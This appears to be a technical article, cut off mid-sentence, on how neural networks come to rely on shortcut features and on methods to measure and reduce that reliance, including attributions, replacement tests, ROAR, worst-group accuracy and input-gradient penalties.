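# Methods that reduce a neural network's dependence on chosen input features

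## What it means for a network to depend on an input feature

A neural network is a function that takes an array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside the function, until its predictions agree with known answers (labels) on a set of examples. Ordinary training scores little besides this agreement, so a network may reach the right answers from inputs that should not affect them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia successfully on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess the label reasonably well from the hospital's rate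 of pneumonia.

Several kinds of methods make a network less sensitive to an input feature chosen in advance. Some add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Others alter the training examples, edit the network's internal activations, or use a network designed so that the feature can change the output only slightly.

The network is a function f(x) with input x = (x₁, …, xₙ). A target feature is an input, or a part of the input, on which someone wants f to depend less, such as the metal token. A core feature is an input that ought to determine the answer, such as the lung tissue. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. People often specify the target feature during training with a mask, an array of the same shape as x with a 1 wherever the input should not matter. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*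 (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) follows this convention and lists hospital tags on X-rays and bandages in pictures of skin lesions among the documented shortcuts. A proxy is another input from which a model can partly recover the target feature. If the hospital with the token also had a scanner that produced darker images, the darkness would be a proxy for the token.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

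*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) motivates its training method with a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients. The model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, although asthma puts pneumonia patients in greater danger. Ross and colleagues write that the model predicted the risk of readmission to hospital. In the original account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), it predicted the probability of death, and readmission was the subject of a separate case study in the same paper.

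The episode comes from a mid-1990s project that compared learning methods for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC (the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, whose rules people could read, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a model that decides whom to admit applies the pattern before patients have received that care.

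The project team inferred that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule, though nobody had observed it in the networks directly. The team judged the networks too risky for real patients, mainly because they might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later found some support for this worry when they fitted a transparent model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause.

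Whether asthma counts as a shortcut here depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) noted in the slides of a talk that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The answer can't be calculated from the network and its training data, so someone who knows the intended use has to name the target feature.

### Dependence and correlation

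Dependence is the amount by which the output changes when a feature changes and everything else stays fixed. It is a property of the function f, whereas correlation is a property of the data. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define the absence of dependence at several scales:

- Globally, f does not depend on xⱼ if some function g of the other inputs alone gives the same output as f everywhere.
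- Locally, at a given x, such a g need only exist in a neighbourhood of x.
- At a single point, the condition is that the derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ equals zero.

For smooth functions, each condition implies the one below it, but not the reverse. The function f(x) = x² has derivative zero at x = 0, but its output changes whenever x moves away from 0. The input gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each input, therefore measures dependence only for very small changes.

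A feature can be correlated with a network's output without affecting it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. The output can be predicted perfectly from x₂, but changing x₂ alone does not change the output.

A model can also depend on an input that by itself carries no information about the label. Such an input is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and x₂ is unrelated to the label y. Since x₁ + x₂ = y, the best linear model adds the two inputs, giving them equal weight. In the paper's medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may still need the patient's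 age to interpret the reading.

Haufe and colleagues also call their model invariant to x₂, meaning that a change in the real quantity x₂ represents would also change x₁, and the two effects on the output would cancel. But if someone edits only the number in the array, x₁ stays the same and the output changes one for one with x₂. Dependence concerns this number that enters the algorithm, which Janzing and colleagues distinguish from the true feature of the object.

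Some target features, such as a pixel, a column or a word, have a definite place in the input array, but a colour cast or a writing style is a property of many inputs together. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the texture of an elephant, which standard image networks classify as an elephant. The texture and the shape lie on the same pixels, so no mask can mark one without the other. Measuring dependence on such a property requires an operation that changes it and leaves the rest of the content alone, such as recolouring an image or rewording a text. Deciding what counts as the rest of the content takes some judgement.

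### Two inputs that always agree

A small example shows why training alone doesn't keep a network from relying on a shortcut. Let the right answer be y = 2x₁, where x₁ is the core feature. The shortcut, x₂, equals x₁ in every training example but equals −x₁ where the model will be used.

A linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can be trained to predict 2x₁ on data where the shortcut feature x₂ always equals x₁. The model outputs (w₁ + w₂)x₁ on this data, so it fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. If x₂ equals −x₁ in use, the model outputs (w₁ − w₂)x₁. A model that fit the training data perfectly then has an error of 2w₂x₁, which is proportional to the weight on the shortcut.

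| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output in training | Output in use | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2x₁ | 2x₁ | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2x₁ | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2x₁ | −2x₁ | 4 |
| (5, −3) | 2x₁ | 8x₁ | 34 |

Training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) that keeps the weights small. Among the models that fit, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, so training with light weight decay leads to it. (With squared error, both weights equal 2m/(2m + λ), where m is the average of x₁², and this approaches 1 as λ approaches 0.) The resulting model outputs 0 for every input in use.

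Every model with w₁ + w₂ = 2 makes identical predictions on all examples of this kind, so neither more of them nor a validation set held back from them would help. Swapping x₁ and x₂ also leaves the training set unchanged, so a procedure that treats its inputs alike has no reason to prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2). That preference has to come from outside the data. For example, a person can mark x₂ in a mask, and a penalty on the derivative ∂f/∂x₂ = w₂ then selects (2, 0).

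Statistical tests of relevance can miss a function's dependence on an input. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a function does not depend on an input exactly when its output is conditionally independent of that input, meaning that the input adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. One of the conditions, non-redundancy, requires the input to still vary when the others are fixed. In this example, x₁ determines x₂ completely, so the condition fails. The output of the (1, 1) model is conditionally independent of x₂ given x₁ on the training data, even though its derivative with respect to x₂ is 1.

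Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network with three layers on an image version of this problem. In their training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the class. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have taken this shortcut, so the preference for location came from the choice of architecture.

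### Why deleting the input is often not enough

In the two-input example, deleting x₂ and retraining is enough, because w₁x₁ fits the data only with w₁ = 2. In real data, other features often remain that act as proxies for the deleted one. The pneumonia records had 46 features, including wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model trained without the asthma column could plausibly recover some of the asthma pattern from these. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes what the model learns about the correlated features.

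Proxies are also hard to find by testing inputs one at a time. Raskutti and colleagues formalise the search as testing whether each input carries information about the protected attribute beyond what all the other inputs carry. If two proxies are identical, this test misses both, because neither adds information to the other. It is safer to measure how well all the remaining inputs together predict the deleted input.

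Deleting a feature can also remove useful information. Asthma raises the risk for a pneumonia patient who stays out of hospital, so a good admissions model would use it, with the opposite sign. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can make this correction by hand in their transparent model by redrawing the curve for asthma. In the suppressor example of Haufe and colleagues, a model without x₂ has only x₁ = y − x₂ and cannot remove the noise. The model that keeps both inputs has weights (1, 1), the same weights that fail in the two-input example. This is a good reason not to judge a model from its weights without knowing how the data arose.

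In images and text, the position of the irrelevant part varies between examples. The pixels that show a bandage in one photograph may show the lesion in the next. Ross and colleagues therefore use a separate mask for each example, arguing that with nonlinear models many features are relevant only in the context of particular examples. They also prefer to discourage the network from using the marked inputs rather than remove them, because masks drawn by people may be imprecise. Where the shortcut shares its pixels with the object, as texture does, blanking out the shortcut also blanks out the object.

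### Attributions

People often discover a shortcut by looking at attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. Many of the training methods penalise attributions on the target feature.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. For a linear model, it is the weights. For a classifier, it points at right angles to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Computing it takes about as much computation as one prediction. However, the gradient can vanish where the output is flat, even if the output depends on the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

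Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by adding up gradients along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, to the actual input x, and the score of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The method requires choosing a baseline and, in practice, computing the gradient 20 to 300 times.

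Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one region at a time, for instance with a grey patch, and scores the region by how much the prediction drops. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on them, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each input by how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

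An input's SHAP score depends on the values used for the inputs not yet revealed. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, f ignores x₂, but x₂ always equals x₁. When both inputs are 1, filling in the missing x₁ with the values that occur with the observed x₂ gives x₂ a score of ¼, while drawing x₁ from its overall distribution gives x₂ a score of 0. Janzing and colleagues argue for the overall distribution because it corresponds to changing an input rather than just observing it. Attribution methods can disagree even with the same baseline. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

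For the (1, 1) model of the two-input example, at the input (1, 1) and with baseline (0, 0), the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give each input a score of 1. These scores correctly describe what the model depends on, but the model still outputs 0 when x₂ changes sign. This raises the questions of how training or design can reduce dependence on a target feature without damaging what the network learns from the core features, and how to measure the reduction when gradients cover only tiny changes and held-out data may contain the same shortcut. It is less obvious whether making a network insensitive to a feature gives a person anything that attributions on an ordinary network would not.

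## How dependence on a feature is measured

Most measures of dependence alter the target feature and record how the network's output or accuracy changes. They differ in how much they alter the feature, what they replace it with, and whether they involve retraining the network afterwards.

### The gradient inside the mask

The cheapest measure is the size of the input gradient on the marked inputs,

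‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖₂,

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Its average over a test set gives a figure for the whole network.

The gradient of a network's output with respect to a feature can be zero even when the output depends on that feature. For example, if f(xₛ) = max(0, xₛ − 1), the gradient at xₛ = 0 is 0, but raising xₛ to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Suppose xₛ measures how strongly a hospital tag shows up on an X-ray, with 0 meaning no tag. If no X-ray in the test set has a tag, the average gradient is zero, but a tag with xₛ above 1 would still change the output.

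The gradient can also overstate dependence. The function f(xₛ) = 0.01 sin(1000xₛ) has a slope of 10 at xₛ = 0, although its output never varies by more than 0.02. Real networks have some of this rapid variation. Ghitu and colleagues note that imperceptible changes to the input can drastically alter the gradient, even in small convolutional networks trained without regularisation.

The result also depends on which output someone differentiates. Many classifiers compute a score z and turn it into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability changes very little with z when it is close to 0 or 1, so a confident classifier can look insensitive to a feature that strongly affects its score. For example, if z = 10xₛ, then at xₛ = 2 the score has a slope of 10 and the probability has a slope of about 0.00000002.

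### Certified intervals on the gradient

One remedy is to bound the gradient over a whole region. Ghitu and colleagues let each masked input move by up to ε while the other inputs stay fixed. They then compute limits ηᴸ and ηᵁ such that

ηᴸ ≤ ∇f(x′) ≤ ηᵁ for every x′ between x − εm and x + εm.

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's computation with a lower and an upper limit. The forward pass gives the range of values that can reach each unit, which determines the range of slopes its activation function can have. The backward pass combines these slopes with the weights to give a range for the gradient.

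For max(0, xₛ − 1) at xₛ = 0, setting ε = 0.5 gives the gradient interval [ηᴸ, ηᵁ] = [0, 0], which proves that the output is constant for xₛ between −0.5 and 0.5. Setting ε = 2 gives [0, 1], which reveals the dependence. The interval also bounds the change in the output, which is at most ε times the larger of |ηᴸ| and |ηᵁ|, summed over the masked inputs. For ε = 2, this bound is 2 × 1 = 2, while the largest actual change is 1.

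The limits are always loose to some degree, because interval arithmetic ignores relations between units. For example, a network that computes max(0, xₛ) − max(0, xₛ) with two hidden units always outputs 0. Around xₛ = 0, each unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1, and the method treats the two slopes as unrelated, so it returns [−1, 1] for the network's slope. A wide interval may therefore be due to the method's looseness rather than the network's dependence on the feature.

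Ghitu and colleagues report κ, the average width of the gradient's interval over the masked features. The width measures how much the gradient can vary, so it can be zero even when dependence is strong. For example, f = 5xₛ has the interval [5, 5]. Certifying independence requires both ends of the interval to be close to zero. κ can also be small because the network responds to very little of its input, so Ghitu and colleagues compare it with the same width for the core features.

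### Replacing the feature

A more direct measure is the change in output when another value r takes the place of xₛ:

Δ(x) = f(x) − f(x with xₛ = r).

The difference Δ between the original output and the output after replacing xₛ with r captures large changes, but its value depends on r. For the function max(0, xₛ − 1) at xₛ = 2, replacing the feature with 0 gives Δ = 1, replacing it with 1.5 gives 0.5, and replacing it with 3 gives −1. At xₛ = 0, every replacement up to 1 gives Δ = 0.

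Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, treat the usual choices as versions of one operation, which averages the output over values drawn from some distribution:

- A baseline always uses the same value, such as zero or grey.
- Marginal replacement draws from the values that the feature takes anywhere in the data.
- Conditional replacement draws only from values that occur together with the other inputs of this example.

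When averaging over several values, it is safer to average the size of each change, since increases and decreases can cancel.

The first two choices can create inputs unlike any the network trained on, such as a photograph with a grey square in it. The output may then change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the network didn't use what the square covers. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, so the drop to 0.5% came largely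 from the unfamiliar inputs.

A result from Lin and colleagues explains why scores on such inputs are hard to interpret. Suppose two models differ by at most d on some region of inputs, and neither ever outputs more than B in absolute value. After the replacement, their averaged predictions differ by at most

dQ + 2B(1 − Q),

where Q is the probability that the altered input falls inside the region. If the region is the real data and the replacement always leaves it, Q is 0 and the limit is 2B, which any two such models satisfy. Two models with identical predictions on all real data can then receive very different scores.

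Conditional replacement keeps Q at 1, so models that agree on the data also agree after the replacement. This is a serious drawback for detecting a shortcut. In the earlier two-input example, the models with weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) agree on every training input. Conditional replacement sets x₂ = x₁, which leaves the input unchanged, so x₂ gets a score of zero in both models. Marginal replacement produces inputs where x₂ differs from x₁, and the models' outputs differ only on such inputs.

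An unfamiliar input can therefore still be relevant. If someone knows which values the feature will take when the network is in use, those values are the natural replacements, even if they create combinations that the training data never contained.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance applies marginal replacement to a whole dataset. It shuffles the column of xₛ among the examples and measures the rise in error:

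PI = average of L(y, f(x^π)) − average of L(y, f(x)),

where x^π is the example with its shuffled value and L is the error on one prediction. In the two-input example, with squared error and inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the (1, 1) model scores 2 on each input. The (2, 0) model scores 8 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. This agrees with a theorem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), by which the importance of a standardised feature in a linear model reflects the square of its coefficient.

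For nonlinear models, shuffling can produce points in regions where the model had no training data. In one of that paper's illustrations, two correlated features put the data along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling one of them spreads the test points over the whole square. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, has to extrapolate there, which makes the feature seem more important than it is. Neural networks showed less of this bias but varied more from one to another.

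*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the example that shuffling can produce records of retired children, and proposes restricted permutations that stay closer to the data. One version maps the data's quantiles to a Gaussian distribution and back, and reproduces the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features vary together. But as with conditional replacement, the more faithfully these permutations preserve the link between a shortcut and the core feature, the less they reveal about a model that relies on the shortcut.

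Permutation importance also fails on a dataset where the shortcut is already random. If xₛ is unrelated to the label and to all the other inputs, shuffling it doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the error stays the same on average, and even a network that relies entirely on the shortcut would score zero. Detecting the dependence requires either shuffling xₛ in data where it still predicts the label or measuring changes in the network's output instead of its error.

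### Removing the feature and retraining

Hooker and colleagues avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), compares attribution methods. It takes the fraction t of pixels that a method ranks highest in each image, replaces them with the average colour c in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network from scratch:

ROAR(t) = test accuracy of a network trained on (1 − Mₜ) ⊙ x + Mₜ ⊙ c,

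where Mₜ marks the removed pixels. The faster the accuracy falls as t grows, the better the attribution method's score.

Researchers tested whether networks need retraining after inputs are removed, using artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and a ranking that put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until the 12 uninformative inputs were gone. Retraining takes more computing time, and the researchers trained five networks for each method and each level of removal.

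ROAR tests a newly trained network, so its results are more informative about the data than about the original network. In the two-input example, the test shows no drop in performance when x₂ is removed, though the original (1, 1) model depended on x₂ as much as on x₁. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is removed. They suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy across several levels of removal. Such a drop may reveal a redundant group, but not which member the original network used.

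*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that an attribution method can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the network. In the paper's counterexample, two inputs are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. The attribution method selects whichever input the model indicates is important, which is the second input half of the time. When ROAR removes the second input, the label can still be predicted from the first. If a processing step discards the model's indication and always ranks the first input highest, ROAR always removes the only source of the label and gives a better score, although the ranking no longer depends on the model.

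The same thing happens with images. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle, although neither choice used any knowledge of the network. Blurring attribution maps makes the removed areas more block-like, and it lowered average accuracy in 150 of 162 comparisons. ROAD, a later variant that avoids retraining, showed the same pattern in 154 of 162. A good score on either test may therefore partly reflect the shape of the removed area.

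### Accuracy when the shortcut fails

Another approach is to leave the input whole and change how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The accuracy gap is

Gap = accuracy with the shortcut intact − accuracy with the shortcut randomised.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset for measuring dependence on a shortcut by pasting pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut is a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. In training, it matches the clothing class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. One test set keeps the training probability, and the other lowers it to 0.1, which is chance for ten classes.

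A network that follows only a 0.95 shortcut would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the second, a gap of 85 percentage points. With a 0.5 shortcut, the gap would be only 40 points, so gaps from datasets with different correlations are not comparable. A network that guesses at random has no gap, so papers need to report both accuracies. A fall in the first accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because using the shortcut raises accuracy on that test set.

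This measure works without masks, but someone has to be able to randomise the shortcut. With data from the field, it is often easier to sort existing examples into groups, usually by label and by presence of the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is then

WGA = the lowest value, over all groups g, of the accuracy on g.

Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 test images. A network that gets 99% of these right and 20% of the other 50 has an overall accuracy of about 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 20%. The low worst-group accuracy shows the network's dependence on the shortcut, but with only 50 images it has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

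A network can have low worst-group accuracy without depending on the shortcut, because a group can be difficult for another reason, such as poor image quality. It can also have high worst-group accuracy and still depend on a shortcut, if nobody labelled that shortcut or if the shortcut changes the network's confidence but few of its decisions.

### Showing the network only part of the image

The patch dataset also allows a test of each kind of evidence in isolation. Dembinsky and colleagues compute

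Φ = accuracy on foreground-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images.

A foreground-only image keeps the clothing and fills the rest with the average background. A shortcut-only image keeps only the patch, the background or the tint, and in these images the shortcut always matches the label. When the shortcut is the background, the area where the clothing was is filled in so that an empty outline doesn't reveal the clothing's shape. The measure is positive when the network performs better from the object than from the shortcut.

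Φ should be reported with the two accuracies it is calculated from, because accuracies of 90% and 50% give the same Φ as 60% and 20%. Φ can also fail to detect a feature that acts only in combination with another. For example, if a network follows the patch whenever clothing is present and guesses otherwise, its accuracy on shortcut-only images is at chance level, even though the patch decides its answer on ordinary images. Both kinds of image also look unlike the training data, which is the same problem that replacement has.

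*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) adds noise to regions of photographs instead of blanking them out, and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Paid annotators looked at visual features that a trained network detects and judged whether each was part of the object, which makes it a core feature. The network's activation maps were used as masks to locate the features in each image. Core accuracy, C, is the accuracy with Gaussian noise outside the core region. Spurious accuracy, S, is the accuracy with noise on the core region, which leaves mainly the surroundings intact.

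A network that withstands noise well will have high values of both and a small gap, whatever it relies on. Relative core sensitivity corrects for this by dividing the gap by its largest possible size:

RCS = (C − S) / (2 min(a, 1 − a)), where a = (C + S)/2.

The denominator is the largest possible gap between C and S when their average is a. Because accuracies lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 2a, its value when S = 0, or 2(1 − a), its value when C = 1, so the denominator is the smaller of the two. A network with C = 0.95 and S = 0.85 has an RCS of 0.5, while one with C = 0.55 and S = 0.45 has the same gap of 0.1 but an RCS of 0.1.

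The formula gives misleading scores when S is 0 or C is 1. A network with S = 0 and any C above zero gets the maximum score of 1, even if C is only 0.05. A network with C = 1 and S = 0.98 also scores 1, although it hardly responds to noise on the object. The masks add uncertainty too. They often missed part of the object, so Singla and colleagues enlarged them. Everything outside the masks counts as non-core, including harmless context.

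Models with similar accuracy on clean images can differ much more in core accuracy. Among the 42 trained models that Singla and colleagues compared, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 points in accuracy on clean images and 9.23 points in core accuracy.

### Cues in text

Blanking out a cue such as a negation can make a sentence ungrammatical. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines a comparison of groups with a replacement test. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a cue if statistical tests show that it occurs with one label more often than chance would explain and a second part of the data confirms the association.

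UNMASK then looks only at texts for which the associated label k is wrong, and compares

P(network predicts k | cue present, k wrong) with P(network predicts k | cue absent, k wrong).

If the first rate is significantly higher, the cue passes the test. Restricting the test to wrong labels is sensible because a network could predict k correctly from the meaning of the text. However, texts with the cue may differ from the others in many ways, so a higher rate does not prove dependence.

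For each remaining cue, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. The cue's own program confirms the removal, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. The measure is the average of

Δp = p(k | rewritten text) − p(k | original text).

A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of k by more than a set threshold and the drop is statistically significant.

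Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to two pretrained text networks, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a dataset in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All ten selected cues passed the rate comparison on both networks. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The largest effect came from removing the overlap between sentences that share more than two words, which lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points on average.

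The cue that failed on both networks, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest association with its label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a network doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation. But this cue's average Δp was −7.4 points, close to the −7.9 of a confirmed cue, and it occurs in only 1% of the texts with its label, so it may have failed because there were too few texts to test. The three cues that failed only on RoBERTa support the conclusion better, because their effects there were below the 3-point threshold.

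On film reviews, the selected cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Thirteen of them had enough examples to test on BERT, and the test confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the network should detect. The rewritten review has to keep that sentiment, so other words presumably express it, and a network that classifies both wordings correctly shows no change. The result covers one training run on each of two datasets.

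In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 preserved the correct label. A rewrite can still change length, style or fluency along with the cue. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together, so Δp is then an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. On a dataset of online comments, all ten cues passed when removed jointly, but one, interjections, failed on BERT when removed alone. UNMASK finds only cues that a short program can detect, so it misses topic and most of style.

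The table compares the measures. A "local" measure gives a value for one input, and a "global" measure describes the network over a dataset.

| Measure | Retraining | Local or global | Labelled groups | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inside the mask | No | Local, tiny changes | No | Mask |
| Certified gradient interval | No | Local, changes up to ε | No | Mask, suitable architecture |
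| Output change on replacement | No | Local, changes of any size | No | Replacement values |
| Permutation importance | No | Global | No | Correct answers, shortcut intact |
| ROAR | Yes | Global | No | Ranking or mask of inputs |
| Accuracy gap | No | Global | No | A shortcut someone can randomise |
| Worst-group accuracy | No | Global | Yes | Enough examples per group |
| Foreground-only minus shortcut-only | No | Global | No | Separable object and shortcut |
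| Relative core sensitivity | No | Global | No | Core masks |
| UNMASK, rate comparison | No | Global | Yes, but a program assigns them | Correct answers |
| UNMASK, rewritten texts | No | Local, then averaged | No | Rewrites that preserve the label |

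## Penalties on input gradients, 1991 to 2017

Adding the size of the input gradient to the training loss can reduce a network's dependence on its inputs. Researchers began doing this in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, and they penalised the gradient on all inputs alike. In 2017, Ross and colleagues restricted the penalty to inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant.

### Double backpropagation

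Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing how the loss changes with each weight. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a second term to the loss so that small changes in the input would change the output less. In the form that later work uses, the loss for one example is

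ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖₂²,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun called the method double backpropagation and reported that it improved generalisation in character recognition. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) later found consistent gains in accuracy on other image classification tasks.

This penalty treats all inputs alike, so it can't separate a core feature from a shortcut. In the two-input example with squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − y) times the weights (w₁, w₂), so it is zero whenever the model fits perfectly. Every model with w₁ + w₂ = 2 therefore has a penalty of zero, including (0, 2), which uses only the shortcut. Penalising the gradient of the output instead gives λ(w₁² + w₂²). For a linear model, this is weight decay, and it leads to (1, 1).

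### Tangent propagation

Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, penalise the gradient only along chosen directions. Suppose a network should give the same answer when someone rotates a handwritten digit slightly. Let s(α, x) be the image x rotated by the angle α. The tangent vector

t = ∂s(α, x)/∂α at α = 0

contains the rate at which each pixel changes as the rotation begins. To compute it, a program rotates the image by a tiny angle, takes the difference from the original and divides by the angle. The output then changes at the rate ∇f(x)·t, and the method adds λ(∇f(x)·t)² to the loss. If the output should change at some other known rate k, the penalty is λ(∇f(x)·t − k)². Several directions can have penalties at once, and their effects combine. For example, a network that doesn't respond to small horizontal or vertical shifts doesn't respond to small diagonal ones either.

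Marking input j in a mask is the same as choosing the tangent vector t that has a 1 at position j and 0 elsewhere. Tangent vectors can also describe features that no mask can isolate. For a red colour cast, t could have a 1 in every red entry of the image. The penalty would then discourage the network from using the overall level of red, but not from using differences in redness between parts of the image.

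A common alternative is to train on distorted copies of the examples. Simard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Training with the penalty became stable after 1,300 passes through the training set, compared with 8,000 when extra points were added along the flat stretches. Each pass was also shorter, so training with the penalty was about ten times faster overall. They attribute the difference to the copies, which closely resemble the originals and so add little information. The test used a network with only 20 hidden units, so it is weak evidence about speed on large networks.

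### How to differentiate a gradient

Training with a gradient penalty requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight, which is a derivative of a derivative. A network with one hidden unit shows what this involves. Let f(x) = vσ(wx), where v and w are weights and σ is the activation function. The input gradient is vwσ′(wx), the penalty is P = (vwσ′(wx))², and

∂P/∂w = 2vwσ′(wx) × [vσ′(wx) + vwxσ″(wx)].

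The weight w affects the penalty both as a factor and by changing the point wx at which the activation function's slope is evaluated. For the common activation function max(0, z), σ″ is zero almost everywhere, so the last term disappears. If wx is negative, the whole expression is zero, so the penalty has no effect on w for this example, although the unit may respond to other inputs.

Etmann (2019) describes the general procedure in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass computes the input gradient. Chained together, the two passes form a network twice as deep, whose final output is the penalty. Backpropagation through this network gives the penalty's derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun had to work these out by hand, but current software does so automatically. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that the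 software has to keep the record of operations that produced the gradient.

Most of the computing time goes into linear operations, meaning matrix multiplications and convolutions. Etmann counts them for a network with L layers:

| Training loss | Linear operations | With L = 10 and C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2L − 1 | 19 |
| Gradient of the training loss | 4L − 1 | 39 |
| Gradient of another single quantity | 5L − 2 | 48 |
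| Gradients of all C outputs, computed separately | 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) | 309 |

Penalising the gradient of the training loss takes less computation than penalising that of another quantity because ordinary training already computes part of it. For networks that use max(0, z), Etmann reorders the calculation for all C outputs, which reduces the number of operations from 300 to 219, excluding those for the gradient of the ordinary loss.

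Approximations can cost less. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) first finds the unit vector d along the gradient and then treats it as a constant. It estimates the gradient's size from the rise in loss over a short step h:

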